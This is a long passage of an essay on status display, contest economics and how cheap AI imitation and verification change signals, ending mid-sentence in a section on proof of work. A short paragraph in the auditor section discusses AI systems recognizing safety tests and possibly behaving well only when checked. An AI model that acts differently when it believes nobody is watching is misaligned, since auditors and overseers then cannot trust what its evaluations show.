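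Hanson's work suggests that the rich will keep seeking other kinds of status. In *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, he argues that status markers reinforce one another, so having some leads people to work harder for more, and that people also gain status by showing a range of abilities. A billionaire whose wealth is already well known might therefore want to show that she has taste. Overcoming Bias' *Dreamtime Social Games* adds that investors may accept lower returns from hedge funds to associate with impressive managers. If so, some of what looks like saving is partly display.

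The figures on saving and giving can't show which of these motives is strongest, because an owner would hold on to her shares whether she wanted to be first on a rich list, run her company or avoid tax.

### How status symbols form in a simulated society

The theories above explain why a status symbol lasts but not why people settled on that one. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto tried to explain this too. Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, propose that people learn what is appropriate for someone like them by watching others, and then do it. In symbols,

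*p*(*a* | *c*, *m*) > *p*(*a* | *c*)

where *a* is a status-seeking act, *c* is the situation and *m* is the memory of having seen others do it. The left side is the chance that someone acts this way with such memories, and the right side is the chance without them.

In the DeepMind model, seeing others admire something changes what a person wants. In a standard signaling model, preferences never change. Spence's worker, for example, studies because the diploma raises her pay, and she would stop if it didn't. Economists can already explain why an elite drops a fashion once others adopt it. Cross and colleagues also wanted to explain how something becomes a fashion in the first place.

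One study simulated 50 residents of Los Angeles, each run by a language model with a life story and a memory. Before acting, each agent considered what kind of situation it was in, what kind of person it was, and what such a person would do. For five simulated days, the agents bid for food, gadgets, clothes and accessories in a market. In the social version, each agent also went on a first date every day. It learned one thing its partner was wearing, such as a Rolex, and the two then talked for 80 turns. The comparison version had only the market.

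| Brands | Social life | Prices | Status goods' share of bids | Status goods' share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | None | Free to change | 12% | 21% |
| Real | Dates | Free to change | 31% | 35% |
| Real | Dates | Fixed | 45% | 48% |
| Invented | None | Free to change | 19% | 18% |
| Invented | Dates | Free to change | 33% | 29% |

Going on dates made the language-model agents buy more status goods, even when the brands were invented and the model couldn't have learned about them in training. The most expensive status good varied between runs, so chance had some influence on what became fashionable. In one run, the price of a Beanie Baby rose from $9 to $200.

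Demand for Labubus, a brand of collectible doll, was 1.45% higher with each 1% increase in price, whereas demand for food was about 3% lower. This looks like the effect Veblen described, but one exception among the many products studied could be due to chance.

Cross and colleagues fixed prices at their starting levels to test whether agents wanted status goods because they were becoming expensive. Purchases of status goods rose to 48%, and the researchers concluded that social influence, not cost, drives demand. The experiment shows only that demand doesn't require a rising price. Luxuries already had high starting prices, so a Chanel handbag could still be evidence of wealth. Stopping a price from rising also makes a product more affordable, so ordinary economics predicts that people will buy more of it.

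The comparison between dates and no dates has a similar weakness. Someone who expects to go on dates has a reason to dress well whether or not she copies anyone. To isolate the effect of seeing others' possessions, the researchers could have let agents go on dates without learning what their partners wore. They also acknowledge that language models give less varied responses than people do. The simulations are therefore better evidence that learned taste could produce status symbols than that it produces most of the status symbols people have now.

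If the theory is right, art could keep its prestige without being especially costly, as long as people still admire it. The simulated agents also made large public donations more often when they had a social life (35% of the time, compared with 26% without one). In another experiment, Cross and colleagues added influencers who praised vintage cameras and other "hipster" goods and called mainstream luxuries inauthentic. Demand for the cameras rose sharply, but the price of Chanel handbags stayed high.

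But the same process could make people admire almost anything. Veblen's leisure class learned dead languages to show that it didn't have to work, while many people now admire those who work long hours. Wealthy owners could come to find an opera house embarrassing and a fast-growing company beautiful.

### Whether human-made goods could become positional

If AI systems can produce good paintings and songs for almost nothing, people won't pay much for quality alone. Human working hours would still be limited, so things made by people could become positional goods, like land with a view.

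Some evidence suggests that people prefer human work. In 2023, C. Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar published six experiments in which people valued art less when it was labeled as AI-made, even when they said they couldn't distinguish it from human art. Seeing the two side by side also made people rate human work as more creative. Ratings in an experiment don't show what a collector would bid, and the preference could fade as people get used to AI art.

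The human-made premium could support many artists without greatly slowing the growth of their patrons' wealth. Suppose 1,000 owners with $10 billion each spend 0.1% of their wealth a year on new work by 10,000 artists. Each artist receives $1 million a year. If the owners become ten times richer and spend the same fraction, each artist receives $10 million for the same amount of work. If one of these owners and an otherwise identical rival who buys no art started with equal wealth, her share of their combined wealth would fall only from 50% to 47.5% in a century. Owners who bid against one another for the best pieces might spend much more.

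Demand for handmade goods as status symbols is fragile, though, because it depends on buyers being able to tell whether a person made something. It also might not favor art. Someone who only wants what others can't have may be as happy with a handmade brick as with a handmade violin. She may also be as happy with a Rembrandt, which earns no living artist anything. She would lose interest if everyone else got one, whereas someone who keeps a bowl because her friend made it would still want it if all her neighbors had handmade bowls.

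## How much competitors spend on display

Owners who bid against one another for the best handmade work could spend far more than 0.1% of their wealth on it. Fiercer competition might therefore increase spending on display, because each rival has to outdo the others. It might instead eliminate display, as Hanson and Bostrom expect, because the money could have gone into growth. Economists study the first possibility with models of contests, in which every rival spends resources to compete but only the winner gets the prize. Rent dissipation is their term for the share of the prize's value that rivals use up in competing for it.

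### Paying for a better chance

Suppose several equally capable firms want a contract worth $100 million, and each builds a pavilion to impress the city that will award it. In a model that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent. A firm that spends *x* while its rivals together spend *R* can expect

profit = *Vx*/(*x* + *R*) − *x*

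where *V* is the value of the prize. One more dollar raises the firm's expected winnings by *VR*/(*x* + *R*)², so it keeps spending until that amount falls to 1. If all *n* firms are alike, *R* is (*n* − 1)*x*, which gives

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

Together the firms spend *n* times as much, or *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

| Firms | Each spends ($ million) | Together they spend | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
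| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

As more firms enter, each spends less but the total rises, and display becomes barely profitable. With ten firms, one that stayed out would give up an expected profit of only $1 million. So fierce competition can produce a lot of display while giving those who display hardly any advantage over a miser who never competes.

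Competitors spend less in total if large displays are disproportionately expensive. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) gives a formula for this case. For example, if doubling a display quadruples its cost, competitors together never spend more than half the value of the prize, however many there are.

### When the biggest display always wins

In an all-pay auction, the firm that spends the most is certain to win, and the losers still pay. With two firms, neither can settle on a fixed amount, because the other would spend slightly more and win. In equilibrium, each picks an amount at random between zero and $100 million, with every amount equally likely. A firm that spends $30 million then beats its rival 30% of the time, so its expected winnings are $30 million and it breaks even on average. It would also break even on average with any other amount in the range.

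Each firm spends $50 million on average, so the two together spend an average of $100 million, the full value of the prize. In a particular contest they might spend almost nothing or almost $200 million. Adding more equal rivals doesn't change the expected total.

Rivalries that last for several rounds can be less wasteful, because a firm that falls behind has less reason to continue and the leader can then spend less. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that expected spending in such contests is always less than the prize. But the upper limit on that spending approaches the full prize as the minimum number of rounds increases.

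### Cheaper display for everyone

AI could make pavilions much cheaper to design and build. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, derives how much each of *n* equal rivals would then build. If each unit of display costs *c*,

display = *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*c*)

Multiplying by *c* gives each rival's spending, and *c* cancels out. If AI cuts building costs to a tenth, two firms will each build a pavilion ten times as large. Each will still spend $25 million and win half the time.

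Frankel and Kartik found a similar result for signals that reveal quality. Suppose that a sender whose quality is 1% higher gets a reward *β*% larger and finds any given display *σ*% cheaper. In a separating equilibrium, the share of the reward that senders use up on signaling is

waste = *β*/(*β* + *σ*)

In a textbook case, both numbers are 1, so senders spend half of what they gain. If every display took a tenth of the resources, they would display ten times as much and still spend half. The share they waste changes if AI helps some senders more than others. If AI narrowed the gap between good and bad senders so that *σ* fell from 1 to 1/3, senders would spend three quarters of what they gain.

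Judges may also become less attentive. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models academic publishing in which AI makes it easy for referees to write something that looks like a review, and their actual effort affects how intensely authors compete. In the pavilion example, suppose the city's officials looked so carelessly that a firm had to quadruple its display to double its odds. By Corchón's formula for such cases, two firms would spend a total of $25 million instead of $50 million.

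### When one rival has better tools

Now suppose AI cuts building costs to a ninth for only one of two firms. Let the favored firm build *G*₁ units of pavilion and the other *G*₂. Each firm builds until one more unit adds as much to its expected winnings as it costs, so

*VG*₂/(*G*₁ + *G*₂)² = 1/9 and *VG*₁/(*G*₁ + *G*₂)² = 1

Dividing the second equation by the first shows that *G*₁ is nine times *G*₂, so the favored firm wins 90% of the time. Each firm spends *V* × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09*V*. Total spending falls from 0.50*V* to 0.18*V* because the weaker firm has little to gain by trying harder and the stronger one doesn't need to.

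| How many times lower the favored firm's costs are | Its chance of winning | Total spending as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 18% |
| 99 | 99% | 2% |

A company that gets a much better AI system before its rivals could thus reduce spending on display for a while. Once the others had the same system, spending would return to half the prize, and the pavilions would be larger than before.

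### Richer and more equal societies

People also compete for rank, which no one awards. *Running to Keep in the Same Place* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2004) models people who divide their income between a visible status good and everything else, and who care how their spending on the status good ranks against other people's. In the model, almost everyone in a richer society spends more on the status good, and a person with a given income is worse off than she would be in a poorer society. An earlier version of the paper (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2002) concluded that people in the richer society also spend a larger share of their income on it. *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) likewise argues that contests for position become more prominent once people have met their basic needs.

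Equality can intensify these contests. Suppose everyone spends a tenth of their income on a car. If incomes are $10,000 apart, someone has to spend another $1,000 to match the car of the person just above her. If they are $1,000 apart, another $100 is enough, so she has more reason to try, and so do the people just below her. The 2004 model predicts that someone with a given low income is worse off in a more equal society. Someone whose income rises as society becomes more equal may still gain. In Hopkins and Kornienko's *Status, Affluence, and Inequality*, raising the lowest incomes makes the poorest better off but can leave people in the middle worse off, even if their incomes rise too.

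More equal prizes have the opposite effect. If the city split its contract so that the winner got $60 million and the loser $40 million, two equal firms would compete only for the $20 million difference and spend a total of $10 million. Hopkins and Kornienko (2010), in *Which Inequality?*, show more generally that smaller differences in what people start with make low- and middle-ranking competitors try harder, while smaller differences in what they can win make them try less. AI could both reduce their effort by making fortunes less equal and increase it by making the rewards for coming first larger.

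The prediction about unequal fortunes depends on people caring only about rank. Hopkins (2021) points out in *Cardinal Sins?* that in rank models and most signaling models, changes among the rich can't affect how much poorer people spend. This conflicts with evidence that people spend more when the rich around them do. If people instead care how far behind they are, growing fortunes at the top can lead the middle class to spend more on display even when its own income hasn't changed. It is therefore hard to say whether greater inequality would increase spending on display, but the models give a clearer reason to expect such spending to rise as societies grow richer.

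### What people spend in experiments

Participants in laboratory contests usually spend more than these models predict. Sheremeta's *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2013) reviewed 30 experiments on the Tullock contest and found significant overspending in 28. The median excess was 72%, with a range of 10% to 256%.

Overspending is worse with more rivals. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues, groups of four and groups of nine each spent more in total than the prize was worth.

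| Players | Predicted total, as a share of the prize | Spending above prediction | Actual total, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 4 | 75% | 61% | 121% |
| 9 | 89% | 230% | 293% |

Some of this overspending is probably error. Mistakes are hard to notice in a contest because a player sees only whether she won, and a mistake often loses her little money. In a four-player contest for $100, a player who doubles her spending from the predicted $18.75 to $37.50 lowers her expected profit by only $3.75. Participants also spend less when they have earned their money than when the experimenters give it to them.

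Many people also seem to enjoy winning. In one experiment, more than 40% of participants spent money on a contest for a worthless prize, and those who did tended to spend more on real prizes too. But some may have bid because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. Overconfidence could also raise spending. In the model in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025), overconfidence always draws more people into the contest and can push total spending above the value of the prize, although very overconfident players try less hard.

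Competitors don't always overspend. In experiments modeled on competition for promotion, where the best performer wins, average effort is close to the predicted level. A capable AI system could also correct its owner's miscalculations, but if she enjoys winning, an obedient system would overspend on her behalf.

### Why selection can favor overspending

A competitor can get ahead of its rivals through extra spending that leaves everyone poorer, itself included. Suppose two firms each spend $25 million competing for the $100 million contract, so each expects a profit of $25 million. If one raises its spending to $40 million, its expected profit falls to about $21.5 million, but its rival's falls to about $13.5 million. Selection favors whoever does better than the others, so it can favor the firm that spent more even though that firm reduced its own expected profit.

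According to Leininger's *Is it really Overdissipation?*, a limited number of rivals who each choose a fixed amount to maximize their own payoff can't together spend the prize's full value, but rivals shaped by evolution can. In the example, the pressure to spend more stops only when each firm spends $50 million and neither expects a profit.

This works if the two firms are the whole population. If a third firm avoids the contest and invests its money elsewhere, it can outgrow both.

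### Rivalry between groups

A country whose people spend half of their returns competing for titles and admiration will fall behind an equally productive country whose people spend a tenth, just as the patron fell behind the saver.

But the frugal country has to restrain its own members. Where nobody else displays, one person can win every prize with a very small display, so others soon have to respond. Laboratory contestants can sometimes avoid this. Sheremeta reports that when two rivals can talk beforehand, they usually agree to spend almost nothing, and that other contestants let a coin flip decide. Agreements are harder to keep among millions of people, but taxes on luxuries or strict customs may limit display instead. The Hutterites' plain dress may be one such custom.

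A group could also reward more useful displays. In a passage posted on Overcoming Bias, Will Wilkinson contrasts Robert Frank, who sees competition for status as mostly waste, with John Nye, who sees it as a source of the effort that makes societies richer. If institutions and norms direct the competition well, nearly everyone can be better off. A country that admired inventors might grow faster than one that admired yachts, and perhaps faster than one with no contests for status.

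### Competitors with little to spare

Poverty limits display more directly. Suppose two rivals for a prize worth 100 each have an income of 105 and need 100 to survive. Each would like to spend 25 on the contest but can spend only 5, so together they spend 10 instead of 50. If only one of them is poor, the richer rival also spends less than 25, because spending about 17 is enough to give her a 78% chance of winning. Loans would weaken this limit if lenders would finance the contest.

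Experiments suggest that smaller budgets reduce spending even when people have money left. In four-player contests for a prize of 120, participants with 60 to spend used 29.3 on average, while those with 40 used 21.0. The predicted amount was 22.5 in both cases, so the smaller budget may have left less room for mistakes. In Sheremeta's review, the two experiments without significant overspending also gave participants small budgets. However, *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) reports that overspending in the same 30 experiments rises and then falls as budgets grow relative to the prize.

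Poor people still want status. *Leapfrogging over the Joneses* (2020) describes consumers at the bottom of the income distribution as the most at risk of overspending. But these consumers live in rich countries and usually have enough to survive some waste. Hanson's future competitors, or Bostrom's uploads, might have so little that even a small waste could kill them.

Display should therefore grow among rich, closely matched rivals who compete for large prizes and have no thriftier outsiders to fear. The owners of AI companies could be in this position for a long time, especially if a world government or lasting property rights protected them from outside rivals. Display should shrink where competitors live near subsistence, or where groups that limit it can take over the wealth or territory of those that don't. Faster growth would speed up such takeovers. Prizes that bring in resources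 to reinvest, such as customers, also sustain display better than admiration does, because winners recover some of what they spent.

### What the money buys

The Tullock model can also describe spending on things other than pavilions, and Corchón applies it to legal fees, lobbying, armies and sabotage. He separates contests that produce nothing of value, such as a fight over a monopoly, from those that produce something useful, such as research. A government concerned with everyone's welfare would stop many of the first kind but might subsidize the second. Bitcoin mining resembles the first kind, because miners compete for new coins by using electricity to make guesses that have no use outside the system.

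High spending on contests is weak evidence that art or charity will survive. Two firms competing for the favor of city officials will spend $50 million on pavilions if the officials admire architecture, but they will spend the same amount on lobbyists if the officials respond only to lobbying.

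## What AI does to signals through cheap imitation and cheap verification

City officials who simply admire architecture will keep rewarding pavilions however firms build them. But an audience that treats a display as evidence will lose interest once it can no longer learn anything from it. AI could cause this by helping pretenders produce displays that used to require ability, or by letting the audience check claims directly, making the display unnecessary.

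### When imitation gets cheaper

In Spence's example, a signal brings a raise of 1, and each unit of it costs a less able worker 1 and an able worker 0.5. Employers must require at least 1 unit to deter less able workers. Suppose the signal is a written job application and AI cuts both costs to a tenth. A less able applicant could then meet the old standard at a cost of 0.1, so employers have to require 10 units instead. Able applicants still bear a total cost of 0.5, and their applications still set them apart.

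The result is different if AI helps the less able more, so that the two costs converge.

| Cost per unit to the less able | Cost per unit to the able | Units needed to deter the less able | What the able pay | What the able keep from a wage of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the signal still works, but able applicants gain only 0.1 from sending it. If half of all applicants were able and employers ignored applications, everyone would earn 1.5. In the last row, any amount of the signal that attracts able applicants also attracts everyone else.

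A cover letter also can't become ten times as good. If the best possible letter counts as 4 units, a less able applicant can send one at a cost of 0.4 and gain 1. Letters then no longer separate able applicants from less able ones, even though costs fell in proportion. Signals with no natural ceiling, such as the size of a cathedral, are less vulnerable to this problem.

Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, also considers the companies that sell AI assistance. As the quality of the letter they aim for rises, weaker applicants start paying for AI sooner than stronger ones, because it saves them more effort. Over some range of quality, a weaker applicant with AI can therefore improve a letter more easily than a stronger one who still writes unaided. Even when employers can still tell the two apart, the extra work that stronger applicants have to do may outweigh everything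 AI saves. A provider can also profit by making its tool better for weaker applicants, because stronger applicants then buy more assistance to stay ahead.

The most able people may respond to cheap imitation by working harder. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. The most able workers buy none, but unless AI output is very cheap, they have to work more than before because everyone below them is submitting more. If the work is useful only as a signal, like a student's problem set, effort falls to zero as the price of AI output falls to zero. Cheap imitation could make the best violinists practice more for a while, and then remove their reason to practice for an audience.

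Signals can also fail when the effort they take depends on something other than the quality they are meant to show. A surgeon's skill at polishing a résumé with AI, for example, has little to do with surgery. Qian and Yu (2026) prove in *Screening AI-equipped applicants* that as applicants differ more in this skill, the best hiring rule approaches one that uses only credentials and work history. Employers who ignore how much work letters take may keep requiring them even when they hardly affect who is hired, so the wasted effort can continue after the letters stop being informative.

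### What happened to cover letters

Two teams studied Freelancer.com, an online labor market where workers bid for short jobs and send a written proposal with each bid. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined about 61,000 coding jobs and used a language model to grade how closely proposals fitted the job. Before the release of ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $25.67. For jobs posted after March 2024, the equivalent reduction was $14.85.

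The old signal, a tailored proposal, worked although it took very little effort. Workers spent about a minute and a half on average between opening a job post and applying. Those who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals and were more likely to finish the job with a top rating. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored, and tailoring no longer predicted how well the job would go.

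Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated what would happen if proposals conveyed nothing about workers' ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, and the total benefit to workers and employers fell by 1%. Employers in the model have little else to judge ability by, since country, reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in it. Able workers also tend to charge more, so employers hire them less often when choosing by price.

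These shifts in hiring come from a simulated market without the signal. Nobody has observed them in the real market, where employers still gave the signal some attention.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used 5.8 million bids for programming and marketing jobs to measure what changed after the platform launched its AI writing tool in April 2023. The link between a tailored letter and a callback, meaning a private conversation with the employer, weakened by 51.8%. Employers relied 22% more on workers' reputation scores when choosing whom to contact, but this reliance didn't clearly change when they chose whom to hire.

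Applicants who didn't use the tool were also worse off. The link with callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some applicants who didn't use the tool may have used other AI, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool launched. But employers also couldn't see who had used the tool, so they had reason to discount every polished letter.

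Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that employers filled and workers completed. This is consistent with the simulation, where the hiring rate falls by only 1.5% and the main change is in who gets the work. Reputation may also have replaced much of the lost information, although Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics reveal little about ability, which makes this less likely. The measurements cover only the first five months, on a platform that displays past reviews. Newcomers have no reviews, so in a market for first jobs there may be nothing to replace the cover letter.

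### Essays, love letters and songs

Imitation is now common even where institutions forbid it. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and Goel analyzed 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that a detector classified as mainly AI-written, although they had to declare that they hadn't used AI. Essay quality rose after ChatGPT appeared, more in grammar and style than in substance.

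Using AI doesn't seem to have helped these applicants. In 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission about 1.5 percentage points lower, after adjusting for hundreds of other characteristics. Unmeasured differences between applicants may explain part of this. But admissions officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written. Given one AI essay and one human essay, they would identify the AI one about 70% of the time, so they also suspected many applicants who wrote their own essays.

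Less suspicious readers keep trusting a signal after it stops being reliable. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that people form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though many people use AI to write them. On Freelancer.com, employers who had hired before cut their reliance on tailored letters by about half, while inexperienced employers cut theirs by just over a quarter. Competitors with capable AI advisers would presumably notice that a signal had become unreliable sooner than either group.

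Partners disagree about what it means to use AI for a personal message. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) describes some who were reassured that the sender had taken the trouble to get the message right, and others who felt betrayed that the sender had handed over something that should have been said personally. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that readers judge messages labeled as AI-assisted to be less warm and to reveal less about the sender's character. It warns that competition could force everyone to write ever more warmly to have the same effect, much as able job applicants have to write ever longer letters.

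People make a similar distinction about art. In one experiment in *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), participants rated AI-assisted creative work lower than human-only work for authenticity (5.3 versus 6.2 on average), love and effort. Yet Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite a blind test in eight countries in which 97% of listeners couldn't distinguish AI music from human music. If listeners care who made a song but can't tell by listening, the musician needs some other way to prove who made it.

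Institutions have begun to demand that kind of proof. In March 2026, the accountancy body ACCA moved its exams back to test centers wherever it could. Candidates still display their skill there, but a supervisor checks that they do the work themselves. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues in which employers and start-up investors chose 4% to 9% less accurately when applicants had access to ChatGPT. It suggests that AI-free evaluations may restore the information that signals used to carry.

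### Bostrom's auditors

Bostrom imagines auditors who would take checking much further by inspecting a client's qualities directly. Their certificates would still be hard to fake, but an honest client could get one for much less than the price of a flamboyant display. AI could bring such auditing closer by reading all of a company's accounts or testing all of its software, where human auditors can only take samples.

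Suppose a false claim earns a liar 1, an auditor catches 10% of liars, and anyone caught loses the gain and pays a penalty of 10. A liar then expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, and so loses on average by lying. Honest people pay only the audit fee. If the auditor inspects one claim in ten, never makes mistakes, and charges 0.2 per inspection, the fee averages 0.02 per claim. By comparison, able workers in Spence's example pay at least 0.5 to be believed.

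This calculation fails if the liar has less than 10 to lose. If she can lose only 2, the auditor has to catch more than a third of liars to deter her. Bostrom's uploads or Hanson's future competitors might have even less to lose because they live near subsistence. Cheap AI inspection helps because it lets an auditor check everyone, so much smaller penalties are enough to deter lying.

Audits can spread even if nobody requires them. Economists explained why in the early 1980s, in work that became the theory of voluntary disclosure. Suppose five borrowers have wealth of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each can prove it for free. If none of them does, lenders assume that each has the average, 3, so the borrowers with 4 and 5 produce their bank statements. Lenders now know that anyone who stays silent has at most 3, and 2 on average, so the borrower with 3 produces a statement too. The average for the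 silent falls to 1.5, so the borrower with 2 also has a reason to disclose. That leaves only the borrower with 1, whose wealth lenders can infer from his silence.

A fee can stop the process partway. If a statement costs 0.6, the borrower with 2 would have 1.4 left after proving his wealth, so he would rather stay silent and have lenders assume he has 1.5. The argument also requires lenders to know that borrowers could have obtained proof, and that the proof is genuine. AI makes documents, like letters, easier to forge, so lenders would have to get the statement directly from the bank.

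Where these conditions hold, showing off can backfire. If a borrower wears a Rolex but doesn't provide a bank statement, lenders will wonder why he withheld it.

### Why suitors don't bring bank certificates

Accounting firms can already certify a single man's wealth, and doctors his health, but hardly anyone uses such certificates when dating. If auditing were as much better than costly signals as Bostrom suggests, courtship should have changed by now.

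Part of the explanation is convention. The first man to produce a certificate would look odd, which is itself a bad signal. Such conventions can last a long time among people, but they are less likely to last among competitors who calculate their gains and losses. Lenders stopped judging borrowers by their suits because those who relied on suits lost money.

A well-chosen bottle of wine also signals more than wealth. It suggests that the buyer knows something about wine and has thought about what his date might like. A bank statement shows wealth more precisely, but handing one to a date suggests poor social skills. And many people aren't looking for wealth, or would be insulted by the suggestion that they were.

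People also tend to use several signals at once. Someone who wants to seem rich usually buys a fairly good car, a fairly good suit and a pleasant house instead of spending everything on the car. Different people see each of these, and a pretender has to fake them all. An audit might therefore add to the existing signals instead of replacing them.

Vaccari's model suggests, however, that display would be needed only for the deterrence that verification doesn't provide. Suppose applicants write letters and can also take a supervised work trial, which costs a less able applicant 1 per hour and an able one 0.2. To deter less able applicants from posing as able, employers have to impose a total cost of 1 on them. If employers can supervise each applicant for only 36 minutes, the trial imposes 0.6 of that cost and the letter has to impose the other 0.4. The trial then costs able applicants 0.12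 and the letter costs them 0.2. If employers can supervise for a full hour, able applicants bear a total cost of 0.2 and don't need to write an impressive letter.

But more checking can leave employers with less information. In the same model, longer trials can lead an AI provider to stop selling to able applicants and start helping weaker ones blend in with them.

### What auditors can't certify

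People who rely on an audit must trust the auditor. Clients usually choose and pay their auditors, who may not want to lose the business. Even an honest certifier may prefer to reveal little. In a 1999 model by the economist Alessandro Lizzeri, a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only that its clients meet a minimum standard, while competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

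AI auditors would have some advantages over human ones. A company could let an AI system read its trade secrets and answer a single question, then delete the system. But the company would have to trust that the system hadn't sent the secrets to a rival, and the rival would have to trust that the company hadn't tampered with the answer. If every auditor used copies of the same model, a flaw in that model could mislead all of their clients in the same way.

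Barker and colleagues point out that future conduct is harder to inspect than present wealth. A bank statement shows what a borrower has today, but he could empty the account tomorrow. Even if an auditor examines a partner's past behavior and present incentives, a new temptation may change what the partner does.

Developers can test an AI system as often as they like, which could make it easier to inspect, but a capable system may recognize a test. Some models have said during safety evaluations that they suspected they were being tested. This suspicion doesn't necessarily change a model's behavior, but an auditor who sees the model behave well can't be sure it would do the same when it believes nobody is checking.

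Costly display doesn't solve this problem either. A disloyal system that behaves well in tests could also compose a symphony for the auditors, and its owner could pay for a cathedral whatever her intentions. Collateral, contracts and a long record of keeping promises are better evidence, because a partner who plans to cheat has more to lose from each. When employers on Freelancer.com stopped trusting cover letters, they turned to work histories, which workers build by doing useful jobs.

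### How much is left of the third premise

The third premise of the signaling reply is that costly display will remain the best way to convey hidden qualities. This is probably false for wealth. Suppose that the patron's display still raises her return from 10% to 11.1% because it convinces partners that she is rich. A rival gets the same 11.1% by hiring an auditor, whose fee takes a hundredth of that return. The rival then grows at 11% a year, while the patron grows at 10% after paying for her display. If growth is continuous, as in the earlier comparison with the saver, the patron's share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to about 27% in a century. She does no better against this rival than she did against the saver when her display earned nothing.

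The premise is also weak for skills that someone can test under supervision. It is stronger for affection and loyalty between people, where the time someone gives up can itself be the evidence. An AI system can write a friend's letters, but it can't sit beside a hospital bed in his place. Playing music together in person also remains good evidence that a group has practiced, since the audience can see who is playing. These displays remain useful despite AI imitation because they take place in front of the people they are meant to convince. Auditing doesn't make them unnecessary either, since no certificate can replace the hours spent.

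Firms and states have fewer signals of this kind. Their AI systems can attend any number of meetings at once, so attendance is weak evidence of how much they value a partner. They can also rely on lawyers, collateral and records, which most friends prefer not to use with each other. The premise is therefore strongest in private life, where it supports some music, hospitality and kindness, and weakest in the competition between large owners that worried Bostrom and Hanson.

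## Burning money and proof of work as machine signals

Large owners would still make some claims that no auditor can check, such as that a new AI service will keep working well for years. A machine could signal such hidden qualities by publicly destroying some of its owner's money, or by spending electricity on a calculation that has no other use, without building anything like a cathedral.

### Why burning money can inform

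In the 1970s the economist Phillip Nelson tried to explain why firms pay for advertisements that contain almost no information about the product. His explanation applies to experience goods, whose quality buyers learn only by using them. *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1984) turned it into a model in which advertising signals quality mainly because of repeat purchases.

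Suppose the first sales of a new product earn its maker 3, whether or not the product is good. If it is good, customers come back and bring in another 7, for a total of 10. Suppose also that customers will try the product only if its maker has publicly wasted 4. The maker of a good product comes out 6 ahead, while the maker of a bad one would lose 1 and so doesn't waste the money. Any required amount between 3 and 10 would deter only the makers of bad products.

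Both makers would have to burn the same 4, but the signal works because they gain different amounts from being believed. The strict commune rule worked the same way, as it was an equal burden on devoted members and free riders. A food stall that serves tourists who never return earns 3 whether its food is good or bad, so a dishonest cook can afford to burn as much as an honest one.

Linnemer (2008) compares this kind of advertising to burning money in public. Machines could do this almost literally by sending digital coins to an address from which nobody can spend them. Anyone could then check the amount on a public ledger, whereas viewers of an advertisement have to guess what it cost.

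Firms often have better signals than burning money. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, a firm can also signal with its introductory price. In markets that rivals might enter, Bagwell and Ramey found no role for purely wasteful advertising. Linnemer notes that a firm needs such indirect signals only when it can't offer a certificate or a warranty. Suppose a good product breaks 5% of the time and a bad one 50%, and the maker promises to pay 8 if it breaks. The promise costs the maker of the good product 0.4 on average and the maker of the bad one 4, which is enough to deter him from making it.

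Burning money also pays off only if the maker survives long enough to profit from it. If the maker in the example has only a 10% chance of lasting until customers return, a good product is worth 3.7 on average and a bad one is still worth 3. Burning 4 would now lose money with either product, and only amounts between 3 and 3.7 would distinguish the good one from the bad one. *Does Competition Increase Advertising?* (Lai and Ng, 2023) adds the risk of a firm's death to the Milgrom and Roberts model and finds that it can either raise or lower the amount of advertising. Fiercer competition therefore doesn't reliably increase this kind of waste, and in the example it narrows the range of amounts that work as a signal.

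### How a computer proves that it has worked

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed requiring anyone who wants to use a shared resource, such as other people's inboxes, to do a moderately hard computation first. According to lecture slides from the University of San Francisco (2017), the computation must be feasible, doing many at once must not reduce the work each one takes, and the answer must be easy to check.

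Hashcash, which Adam Back devised independently in 1997, meets these requirements with a hash function, a program that turns any text into a string of bits that nobody can predict without running it. To send an email, the computers do the following:

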